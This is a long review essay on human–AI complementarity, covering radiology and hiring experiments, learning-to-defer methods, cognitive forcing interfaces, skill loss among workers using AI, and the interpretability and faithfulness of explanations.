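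Most of these were laboratory tasks that a person and a machine could each complete alone, because the review required a separate score for each. It therefore leaves out work that neither could do without the other. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the pair, since random error can push either score up. Still, a simple count gives a similar result. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites an earlier review of 53 articles in which the assisted person did best in only 16.

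### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment shows where the gains from pairing a person with an AI system can be lost. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

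The researchers scored how well the radiologists and the AI, CheXpert, ranked sick patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgements with the AI's predictions scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but were no more accurate on average and took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when they put the chance of disease near zero, and less accurate when they were in the uncertain middle range, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

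To find the reason, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In a simplified form, their model is:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before)

A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence and their own view a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own view. If a radiologist thinks disease is 50 per cent likely and then sees a prediction that should multiply the odds by ten, their estimate should rise to 91 per cent. With a weight of 0.26, it rises to only about 65 per cent.

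The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own. Both were based on the same X-ray, so part of what the AI reported was already in the radiologist's judgement, and the radiologists in effect counted some evidence twice. Their other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, would have reduced its benefit without making anyone perform worse.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide up cases for one condition, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, a radiologist should be involved in only 51 per cent of cases. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, instead of making the mistakes described above, many more patients would benefit from having a radiologist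 use the AI's prediction.

CheXpert is an old model, and the participants had only brief training and fifty example cases to learn how to interpret its numbers. Longer experience with feedback might have changed the result. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that radiologists and AI can be substitutes in reading a scan but complements in the whole job, which includes many other tasks.

### Experiments with language models

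Most of the systems in the 2024 review were classifiers that picked from a list. Language models can also draft, explain and answer questions, and Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that this would make complementarity easier to achieve. They have since tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for, read and extract data from peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which overlapped with the earlier review.

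The averages hardly changed. People with generative AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Without eight outliers, it shrinks to −0.20, close to the 2024 figure. The agents could have made mistakes when extracting the data, although a different model audited 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that many of these experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced, because peer review takes time.

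The 2024 review found only three experiments that divided a task between the person and the AI, too few to draw a conclusion. In the new data, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they tested many such factors and the experiments differed in other ways. The pattern agrees with the radiology result, where dividing up cases worked better than joint reading.

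In some experiments, people working with an AI system have done better than either could alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, people who managed stock with help from a language model did better than people who had only a conventional optimisation algorithm, and better than a fully automated combination of the algorithm and the model. The paper also calculates a minimum share of participants who must have benefited from the collaboration, to rule out the possibility that strong workers simply ignored the model and weak ones copied it. In an online hiring exercise by McLaughlin and Spiess, people did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm when the recommendations targeted the cases people found uncertain.

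Results for human-AI pairs have been less encouraging in forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how much human and model errors must differ for a pair to do better than either alone, and reports that current models do not naturally meet the conditions on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect. A more accurate model does not solve this problem if its remaining errors are ones people also make.

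### Does automation have to be nearly flawless?

Supporters of augmentation often argue that it is easier than automation. Autor and Manyika (2025) write in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that an automation tool must be nearly flawless almost all of the time to be useful, while a collaborative tool can be useful even if it is much less reliable. For example, a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible, but nobody would accept a lift that regularly stuck between floors.

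In Autor and Manyika's examples of automation, such as lifts and automatic gearboxes, a failure affects the user before anyone can inspect it. Their most serious example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot switched off, leaving the plane to pilots who had little recent practice in flying by hand. They stalled an aircraft that was otherwise working. The claim seems right for systems like this, where a startled person is the last safeguard.

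A lot of office work is different, because a client can look at the result before using it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work of this kind, using 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

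In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model passed 41.3 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent for its predecessor and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika thought AI would probably not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. On these projects, it has moved a good part of the way towards full automation in about a year.

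An agent that fails on 59 per cent of projects is nowhere near flawless, but it can still save money. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer for $200 only if the agent fails. Running the agent and checking its work cost $50 together. With a success rate of p, the expected cost is:

$50 + (1 − p) × $200

This is less than $200 whenever p is above 25 per cent. At 2.5 per cent the expected cost is $245, so using the agent would waste money. At 41.3 per cent it is about $167. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings is similar. For each project it uses the cheapest method that succeeds, human or AI, but it leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

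Automation, then, requires that failures do little total harm. One way to achieve this is to use a nearly perfect system. Another is to automate only the cases where a system is reliable. Agarwal and colleagues would give about half of their cases to an AI that makes many errors overall, because it is reliable when it estimates that the probability of disease is close to zero.

A collaborative tool can be fallible as long as its user can tell when it is wrong, or loses little by following it. Doctors can spot errors more easily with a stethoscope, which gives them something to interpret, than with software that gives a diagnosis. CheXpert was better than most radiologists but did not help them on average. Autor and Manyika say that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but it did not change significantly. They blame the tool's design, which was meant to automate diagnosis and was not transparent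 enough for doctors to know when to trust it. They may be right, but the experiment did not compare CheXpert with a more transparent tool.

The index never tests a freelancer working with an agent, so it cannot show whether collaboration would have done better. It also excludes projects that required interaction with the client, where a person might have contributed most.

### Chess, and whether the advantage lasts

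Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as teams. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Once both players could check tactics with a computer, much of Kasparov's advantage disappeared.

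In 2005, eight years after a computer had beaten the best human chess player, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Teams of people with computers did better than the strongest computers playing alone, an example of complementarity. The winners, two American amateurs with three ordinary PCs, beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' method of directing the machines and comparing their suggestions.

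The advantage of pairing a person with a chess program did not last at normal playing speeds. Programs kept improving, and a grandmaster who overrules one today will usually make the position worse. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, is harder to judge because nearly all top-level games end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to show an advantage. Nobody ran a controlled experiment while the programs were improving, so it is uncertain when people stopped adding anything.

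The more accurate a system is, the less a person can add to it. When a system is right 85 per cent of the time, a person can improve accuracy by at most 15 percentage points. At 99 per cent, the most they can add is one point, and wrongly rejecting little more than 1 per cent of the system's correct advice would cancel that gain. To stay useful as systems improve, people would have to become much better at judging advice.

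Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of people who count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. The outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, the pair does best at first, and the AI alone overtakes it as it improves.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, a better one produces complementarity, and a still better one should work alone.
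- With high overlap, there is no stage at which the pair does best. The task should pass straight from the person to the AI.

In all three cases, automation eventually becomes the better option if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Learning to use AI well can delay this.

Chess is an unfavourable test for people in one respect, because players and programs both have the whole board available. A person can help only by catching errors the program makes, and those run out as the program improves. A radiologist who knows about a patient's cough has information that no improvement in image reading will supply. This kind of advantage is stable if the AI draws on a fixed set of sources, as Amin and colleagues assume, but in practice someone can add sources. Agarwal and colleagues explain that developers rarely train on clinical histories because removing private details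 from the text requires manual review. That obstacle is legal and logistical, and a hospital that overcame it could give the software the same history that its radiologists read.

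## How to design AI systems for shared work

Autor and Manyika use CheXpert as an example of a tool built to automate diagnosis and then given to doctors as an aid. This X-ray software did not help the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. A radiologist who disagreed with it could only choose between its probability and their own, whereas two doctors who disagree can ask each other what they have overlooked and may arrive at a third diagnosis.

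Autor and Manyika conclude that a tool built to automate a task makes a bad collaborator when it fails to do so. Automation is meant to remove the need for the user's expertise, so designers have little reason to keep the user informed or in practice. When the tool fails, a badly prepared user has to take over the whole task. This seems right for CheXpert and for autopilots, but too broad as a general rule, since a client can reject an AI agent's bad animation.

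Designers building AI for shared work can change what the model learns, which cases reach the person, or when the person sees the model's advice.

### Training for the team's result

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argued that this is the wrong target if a person reviews the output. In their set-up, a classifier gives an answer with a confidence score, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the case costs λ points of effort and produces the right answer with probability a. A rational person then accepts the classifier's answer when:

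confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who never makes mistakes (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the confidence threshold is 0.75. The person will solve any case below the threshold themselves, so the team gains nothing if the classifier becomes more accurate on cases where its confidence stays at 0.6. Improving the answers that the person will accept would be better, even if the others get worse. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score.

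The results were mixed. On intensive-care records, where the task was to predict which patients would die, a linear model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected score also rises with the model's confidence in the right answer. When the researchers counted only whether each decision was right or wrong, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It fell on all four real datasets, with both kinds of model they tried. On the reoffending data and one of the credit datasets it fell to 0.5, the score the person would get by solving every case alone, apparently because the trained classifier was never confident enough to be worth consulting.

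No people took part in these tests, but a later experiment with real users supports the basic claim that accuracy alone is a poor guide to usefulness. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39 per cent. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama raised them by 16, with overlapping margins of error. Llama helped people even though it was too inaccurate to automate the task, which is another reason not to take Autor and Manyika's rule too literally.

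Researchers have since applied the idea to training language models. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that scores each reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation would go, so a clarifying question can score higher than an immediate answer to a vague request. In a study with 201 judges, the method increased user satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time users spent by 10.4 per cent. The training depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. *ComplLLM* (2026) instead describes how to train a model to find information in a text that the decision-maker has not yet used.

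### Advice that allows for how people respond

McLaughlin and Spiess include the user's actual response in the design problem, whereas Bansal and colleagues assumed a rational user. In their set-up, an algorithm and a person have different but possibly overlapping information about a case. The algorithm can recommend acting, recommend not acting, or make no recommendation. The designer tries to choose the recommendations that lead the person to the best decisions, even if others would be more accurate.

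Nobody can observe what the same person would have done on the same case with different advice. McLaughlin and Spiess simplify this problem by assuming that advice never pushes people toward the opposite of what it recommends. They can then describe a person's behaviour on any case by the decision that person would make without advice and whether they would follow advice if they got it.

- If there is advice and the person follows it, the decision equals the advice.
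- Otherwise, the decision is the one the person would have made without advice.

Statisticians use similar reasoning for medical trials in which some patients don't take the drug they were assigned. In hiring, this means a recommendation to hire matters only for applicants whom the manager would reject without it but hire with it. The designer should therefore ask whether those applicants are good on average. A conventional algorithm is based on all applicants with the same characteristics, including many whom the manager would have hired anyway.

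McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant judged 25 hypothetical applicants and could earn a bonus for being right. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 per cent for sales and 40 per cent for communications. A perfectly rational decision-maker with either the role or the personality type would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

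| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |

The predictive algorithm gives the most accurate advice possible from personality alone. The complementary algorithm differs only on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them, and participants already knew to hire engineers. Fewer than half of the type E applicants for the other two roles were good, and participants needed help with these applicants. Participants with the complementary algorithm went against its advice more often than those with the predictive one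 (26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent), but made better decisions.

The complementary triage algorithm should have been the best, since a perfectly rational person would have made only one mistake with it, but real participants did about as well with the simpler complementary version. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people have more trouble using complicated advice well.

The game's designers knew exactly how role, personality type and quality were related, so they avoided the hardest part of the problem. A real employer does not know what a manager will learn in an interview. The designer also has to assume when people will follow advice, and people may behave differently once the algorithm changes. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest a partial solution for cases where people are more willing to take advice on decisions they would get wrong. The designer can then train the algorithm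 on the mistakes people make when they work unaided, which many organisations could find in their records.

### Letting the system choose who decides

Advice leaves every decision with the person. Learning to defer divides the cases instead, so that the system answers some and passes the rest to a person. In simple form, training tries to minimise this loss:

loss = average over all cases of [(1 − r) × system's error + r × person's error]

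Here r is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it, and each error term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The loss is lowest when the system passes on exactly the cases where the person is more likely than the system to be right.

This loss is hard to minimise directly because each prediction scores either 0 or 1, while training works by small adjustments. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced a smooth substitute. They treated "pass it on" as an extra answer, which training rewards on examples the person got right. They proved that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute leads to the same best rule as minimising the original loss. The system learns to classify and to defer at the same time, so it can concentrate on the cases where the person is weak.

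Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person who made the same mistakes as an average human annotator. The simulated person was right on 95.2 per cent of all the images, but on only 91 per cent of the cats. The system classified about half of the images itself and got 99.2 per cent of those right. Together, the system and the simulated person scored 96.3 per cent. An older method, which trained the classifier without regard to the person and then compared the classifier's confidence with the person's, scored 95.1 per cent, no better than the person alone.

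Mammography screening suits this kind of division because most scans are normal. A 2023 review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, describes a simulation on past scans in which software cleared the normal ones, recalled the suspicious ones and sent the rest to radiologists. This cut the radiologists' workload by 62.6 per cent and false alarms by 25.1 per cent, without missing significantly more cancers.

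A fair person and a moderately biased system can also make a very biased team. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often inoffensive tweets were flagged as offensive when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated moderator alone and 0.226 for a classifier alone, but 0.449 when the older confidence method divided the tweets between them. Their own method did not do significantly better.

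Most versions of learning to defer also assume that a person's accuracy never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly recognised 83 per cent of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72 per cent in the late morning. A fixed rule would keep sending them the same cases. Mou and colleagues let the rule depend on the time and the person's recent performance. On the same kind of photographs, this raised team accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points, depending on which annotator's pattern of decline they simulated. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds that each case passed on tires the person for the next one, so the system should plan the whole session.

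These improvements require a running record of each worker's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use this record to monitor individuals, and recommend using it only for decisions about deferral.

People may also behave differently when they know why they were given a case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), participants scored 60.4 when told that a model had deferred a case and 57.4 when not told. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, reports an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI system delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

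### Thinking before the advice appears

Changing an interface can change how people use an AI's advice, even if the model stays the same. Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a problem before they can see the advice. They aim to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting advice when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to commit to an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, others had to wait for it, and others had to click a button to request it.

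Participants still accepted some wrong suggestions, but fewer than people who received only a suggestion and an explanation. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for companies that sell software on user satisfaction. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer first can also make people rely on the AI too little. In all seven of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, clinicians committed to a diagnosis first, and in four they stuck to it too often. Cognitive forcing therefore seems most useful when people trust a system too much, and it could do harm when they already trust it too little.

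A related design has the person write a complete draft, which the AI then criticises. Thakkar and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025). Reviewers for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, wrote their reviews as usual. A language model then pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks in about 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback. About 27 per cent of those who received it revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

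With an AI critic, the person remains the author, and a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to dismiss it. But the critic saves no labour, because the person still writes the whole draft and then has to read the criticism too. A more informative review also does not necessarily lead to a better verdict on the paper.

### One person and several agents

All of these methods assume one person, one system and one decision at a time. A worker with a team of AI agents has a job closer to a manager's, dividing up the work, setting budgets and checking results. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose to support this worker with coordination algorithms and with payment schemes that reward agents, or the companies that provide them, for good work.

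Budgets are their simplest example. Agents can run up large bills, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen know of a student who accidentally used up a whole course's allowance. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen ask a language model only to estimate how the quality of each task would improve with more spending, and a conventional algorithm then finds the best way to divide the money among the agents. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting the model divide the money, especially when the budget was tight or the project was hard. Models seem better at predicting what a task needs than at working out the best allocation.

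A second problem is deciding which steps to give to the agents. Demirer and colleagues model work as a sequence of steps in which a person has to check whatever the AI produces. If AI can do steps two, three and four of a report, a person can check each step separately, or let the AI do all three in a row and check only once. Steps that AI can do are therefore worth more when they are next to each other. Small improvements in a model may change nothing until a longer chain of steps becomes reliable enough, at which point the firm suddenly reorganises the whole job.

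The payment schemes deal with effort that the user cannot observe. A user who pays for a summary of medical records can't tell whether the provider used its best model or a cheap one. Saig and colleagues used data from three OpenAI models to calculate the best contract for this situation. Under this contract, the user first checks the length of the output, which is free, then pays for a closer inspection only if the output is short, and rewards short outputs that pass. The user was 14 per cent better off than under the best simple contract, which paid according to length alone.

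None of these experiments involved human managers, so it is unknown whether such tools would help people supervise agents better. The contracts also assume that agents act as if they wanted money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that this partly conflates an agent with the company that sells it.

From a worker's point of view, the larger problem is that Demirer and colleagues look for the arrangement with the lowest production cost. That objective doesn't ensure that the person gets interesting work, or even enough information to supervise well. A single check at the end of a long chain is cheap partly because the person sees little of what happened. An error in step two may be much harder to find after steps three and four have built on it.

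### Spreading skill and losing it

A tool that improves a worker's output today can leave them better or worse at the job next year. The best evidence of improvement comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 chat support workers while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies the best workers tended to give. It suggested replies during each chat, and the worker could use, edit or ignore them.

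The staged introduction let the economists compare workers who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised productivity by roughly 14 per cent on average, and less experienced workers resolved about 35 per cent more issues per hour, according to the summary in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The most skilled workers gained little, and the quality of their work may have declined slightly. The weaker workers also began to write more like the stronger ones.

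During outages, people who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the assistant is an expertise-leveling technology. It spread the best workers' knowledge to everyone else, but the best workers benefited least. The study did not test the assistant alone, so it cannot show whether workers using the assistant did better than it would have done without them.

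Doctors who perform colonoscopies had the opposite experience. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

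The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of about a fifth within months would be alarming. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also measured only colonoscopies done without AI, so a patient whose doctor always has a working system may be no worse off.

A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence on beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group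 finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Those who let it write the code or relied on it to fix their errors generally scored below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain concepts or questioned it about the code it had produced scored 65 per cent or more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious. They also took the quiz right after one short session, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a year of work.

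Skill loss is a design failure only if someone still needs the skill. Few people mind that drivers of automatic cars never learn to change gear. Pilots, however, still need to know how to fly because they have to take over when the autopilot switches off. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects speed, pitch and direction onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who continues to fly the plane. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Autor and Manyika report fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing, but they give no figures.

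The support assistant is somewhat like the head-up display, because workers still conducted each conversation and saw how the customer reacted. That may be why they kept what they had learned. A programmer who pastes in working code doesn't get this kind of practice. This explanation is plausible but not established, because nobody has directly compared the two kinds of design in one occupation.

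### What workers want and what developers intend

Designers could ask workers what would help. Ranjit and colleagues surveyed 202 American workers about 171 computer tasks they knew well, and asked 197 developers how they would design AI for the same tasks. Both groups used five-point scales to rate the traits a system should have. The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by using GPT-4o to simulate further answers.

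Workers and developers disagreed most about whether systems should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers preferred. The average gap was 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where the difference was significant. It was especially wide in production and engineering, where vague wording can waste materials or cause structural failures. Workers also wanted tolerant, practical and flexible systems, while developers leaned towards strict, imaginative and determined ones. For example, software that enforces deadlines would not suit a teacher who wants to accept late coursework without a harsh penalty. Both groups agreed that systems should be personalised and open to challenge.

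The developers were recruited online and mostly worked in software, data or IT. They described what they would build, and few of them are likely to have designed products for farms or schools. Most of the sector figures come from simulated answers, although the main disagreement over politeness appeared in the human answers too.

Ranjit and colleagues also found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI, as judged by patents, with happiness and freedom in how they did them. Tasks that depended on relationships and in-person contact were less exposed. The simulated ratings also linked exposure to creativity, but this link did not appear when the researchers used only real workers' answers.

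If this pattern holds, a tool can save time by taking over the part of the job that the worker most enjoys. Ranjit and colleagues suggest asking workers to write down two or three ideas before the AI produces a draft, offering them several alternatives, and letting them mark the stages they want to do themselves. These suggestions, which nobody has tested yet, resemble cognitive forcing, but they are meant to protect the worker's enjoyment and sense of ownership as well as accuracy.

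Research of this kind may also be slow to reach products. Constantinides and Quercia report that AI patents cite only 13.4 per cent of papers from the main conferences on human–computer interaction, compared with 25 per cent for fields such as computer vision.

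## What interpretability and control mean, and whether workers benefit from them

A critic that comments on a draft, or an assistant that suggests replies, helps only if the person can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The second premise of the case for augmentation is that people can do this only with systems they can understand and direct. A system can have one of interpretability, explanation and control and lack the others, though discussions of this premise often conflate them.

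### Five properties that can come apart

| Property | Meaning | A case with little of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent interpretability | A person can read the model's own computation | A pricing formula that an estate agent must apply even where it is plainly wrong |
| Post hoc explanation | A separate method accounts for an output after training | A justification that one language model writes for another's answer |
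| Faithfulness | An explanation reflects the computation that produced the output | A full printout of a neural network's arithmetic, which nobody can follow |
| Predictability | A person can tell in advance what the system will do | A traffic light on a fixed timer, for a driver who knows nothing about its wiring |
| Controllability | A person can direct, correct or stop the system | A chatbot that a user can stop in mid-reply without knowing why it wrote anything |

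Faithfulness is hard to establish because an explanation can sound right and still be wrong. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a test that involves changing the input or the model. Suppose an explanation attributes a loss of 20 points on a credit score to a past bankruptcy. If someone deletes the bankruptcy from the application, the score should rise by about 20 points. In general, the explanation is faithful if, for every permitted change:

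|actual change in output − change the explanation predicts| ≤ tolerance

The permitted changes also have to resemble the model's training data. If no application in that data had that field blank, a blank may change the model's output simply because it is unfamiliar.

Many post hoc methods cannot guarantee this. For example, researchers often train a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's internal values. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it.

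Nor can users be expected to notice an unfaithful explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Some participants also saw R1's reasoning trace, the working it generates before it answers. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants rated the other model's argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own trace. (The trace may not be faithful either.)

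Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that builds inherently interpretable language models. In these models, the score for each possible next fragment of text is a sum:

score = contributions of named concepts + unexplained remainder

A user can turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes, so the same parts can be used both to interpret the model and to control it. The developers do not claim that anyone can understand the whole model. They also warn that a part labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label misleading even if the arithmetic were correct.

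### Why a worker might need to understand a tool

Interpretability is usually a means to goals such as safety, better decisions or accountability, and sometimes it is the wrong means, as Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation*.

People most often want interpretability so that they know when to override the system. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, which gives a doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The paper also mentions learning as a reason, since a model that outperforms experts may have found a pattern that they could use themselves if someone could explain it to them. Workers may also have to justify a decision. A bank employee who turns down a loan owes the applicant a reason, and European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the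 logic involved" in decisions by algorithms.

These reasons call for different properties. A worker needs signs that an answer is wrong in order to override it well. A worker who wants to learn needs an explanation that is true of the world, whether or not the model used it. A loan applicant needs a faithful explanation, because a rejection letter that cites income when the model relied on a postcode gives a false reason, even if it sounds sensible.

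People also work well with many tools they don't understand. Experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to go wrong there, though few could describe the algorithm. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A patent examiner who gets a document from More Like This can judge its relevance by reading it, without knowing why the software picked it. The customer support workers in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study seem to have learned from suggested replies without needing to know how the model chose them.

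The user in each case has some other way to judge the tool, such as long experience of its failures, trials on many patients, or an output they can inspect directly. The same is true of the contractor's laser level. Researchers have run many experiments on tools whose errors are harder to spot.

### Seeing how a model works

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Participants saw either the weight it gave to each fact or only its prediction. On all but one flat, every version made the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so differences in behaviour came from the display.

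In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the simple model's two weights were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst, behind even those who saw no weights, so showing users a model's weights does not ensure that they can predict its output. But participants followed the simple model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. On ordinary flats, they would have done better, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

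More surprisingly, participants who could see the weights corrected a large pricing error less than those who could not. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants priced every flat before they saw the model, and those with a readable model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, participants saw a short note that the flat had an odd layout, and the gap between readable and opaque models nearly disappeared. The participants were not property professionals, and in the first three experiments they received a fixed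 fee regardless of accuracy. An estate agent with money at stake might make better use of the weights.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

A list of weights describes a whole model, but most software for workers would explain one answer at a time, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of this kind with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

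Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the result on any of them.

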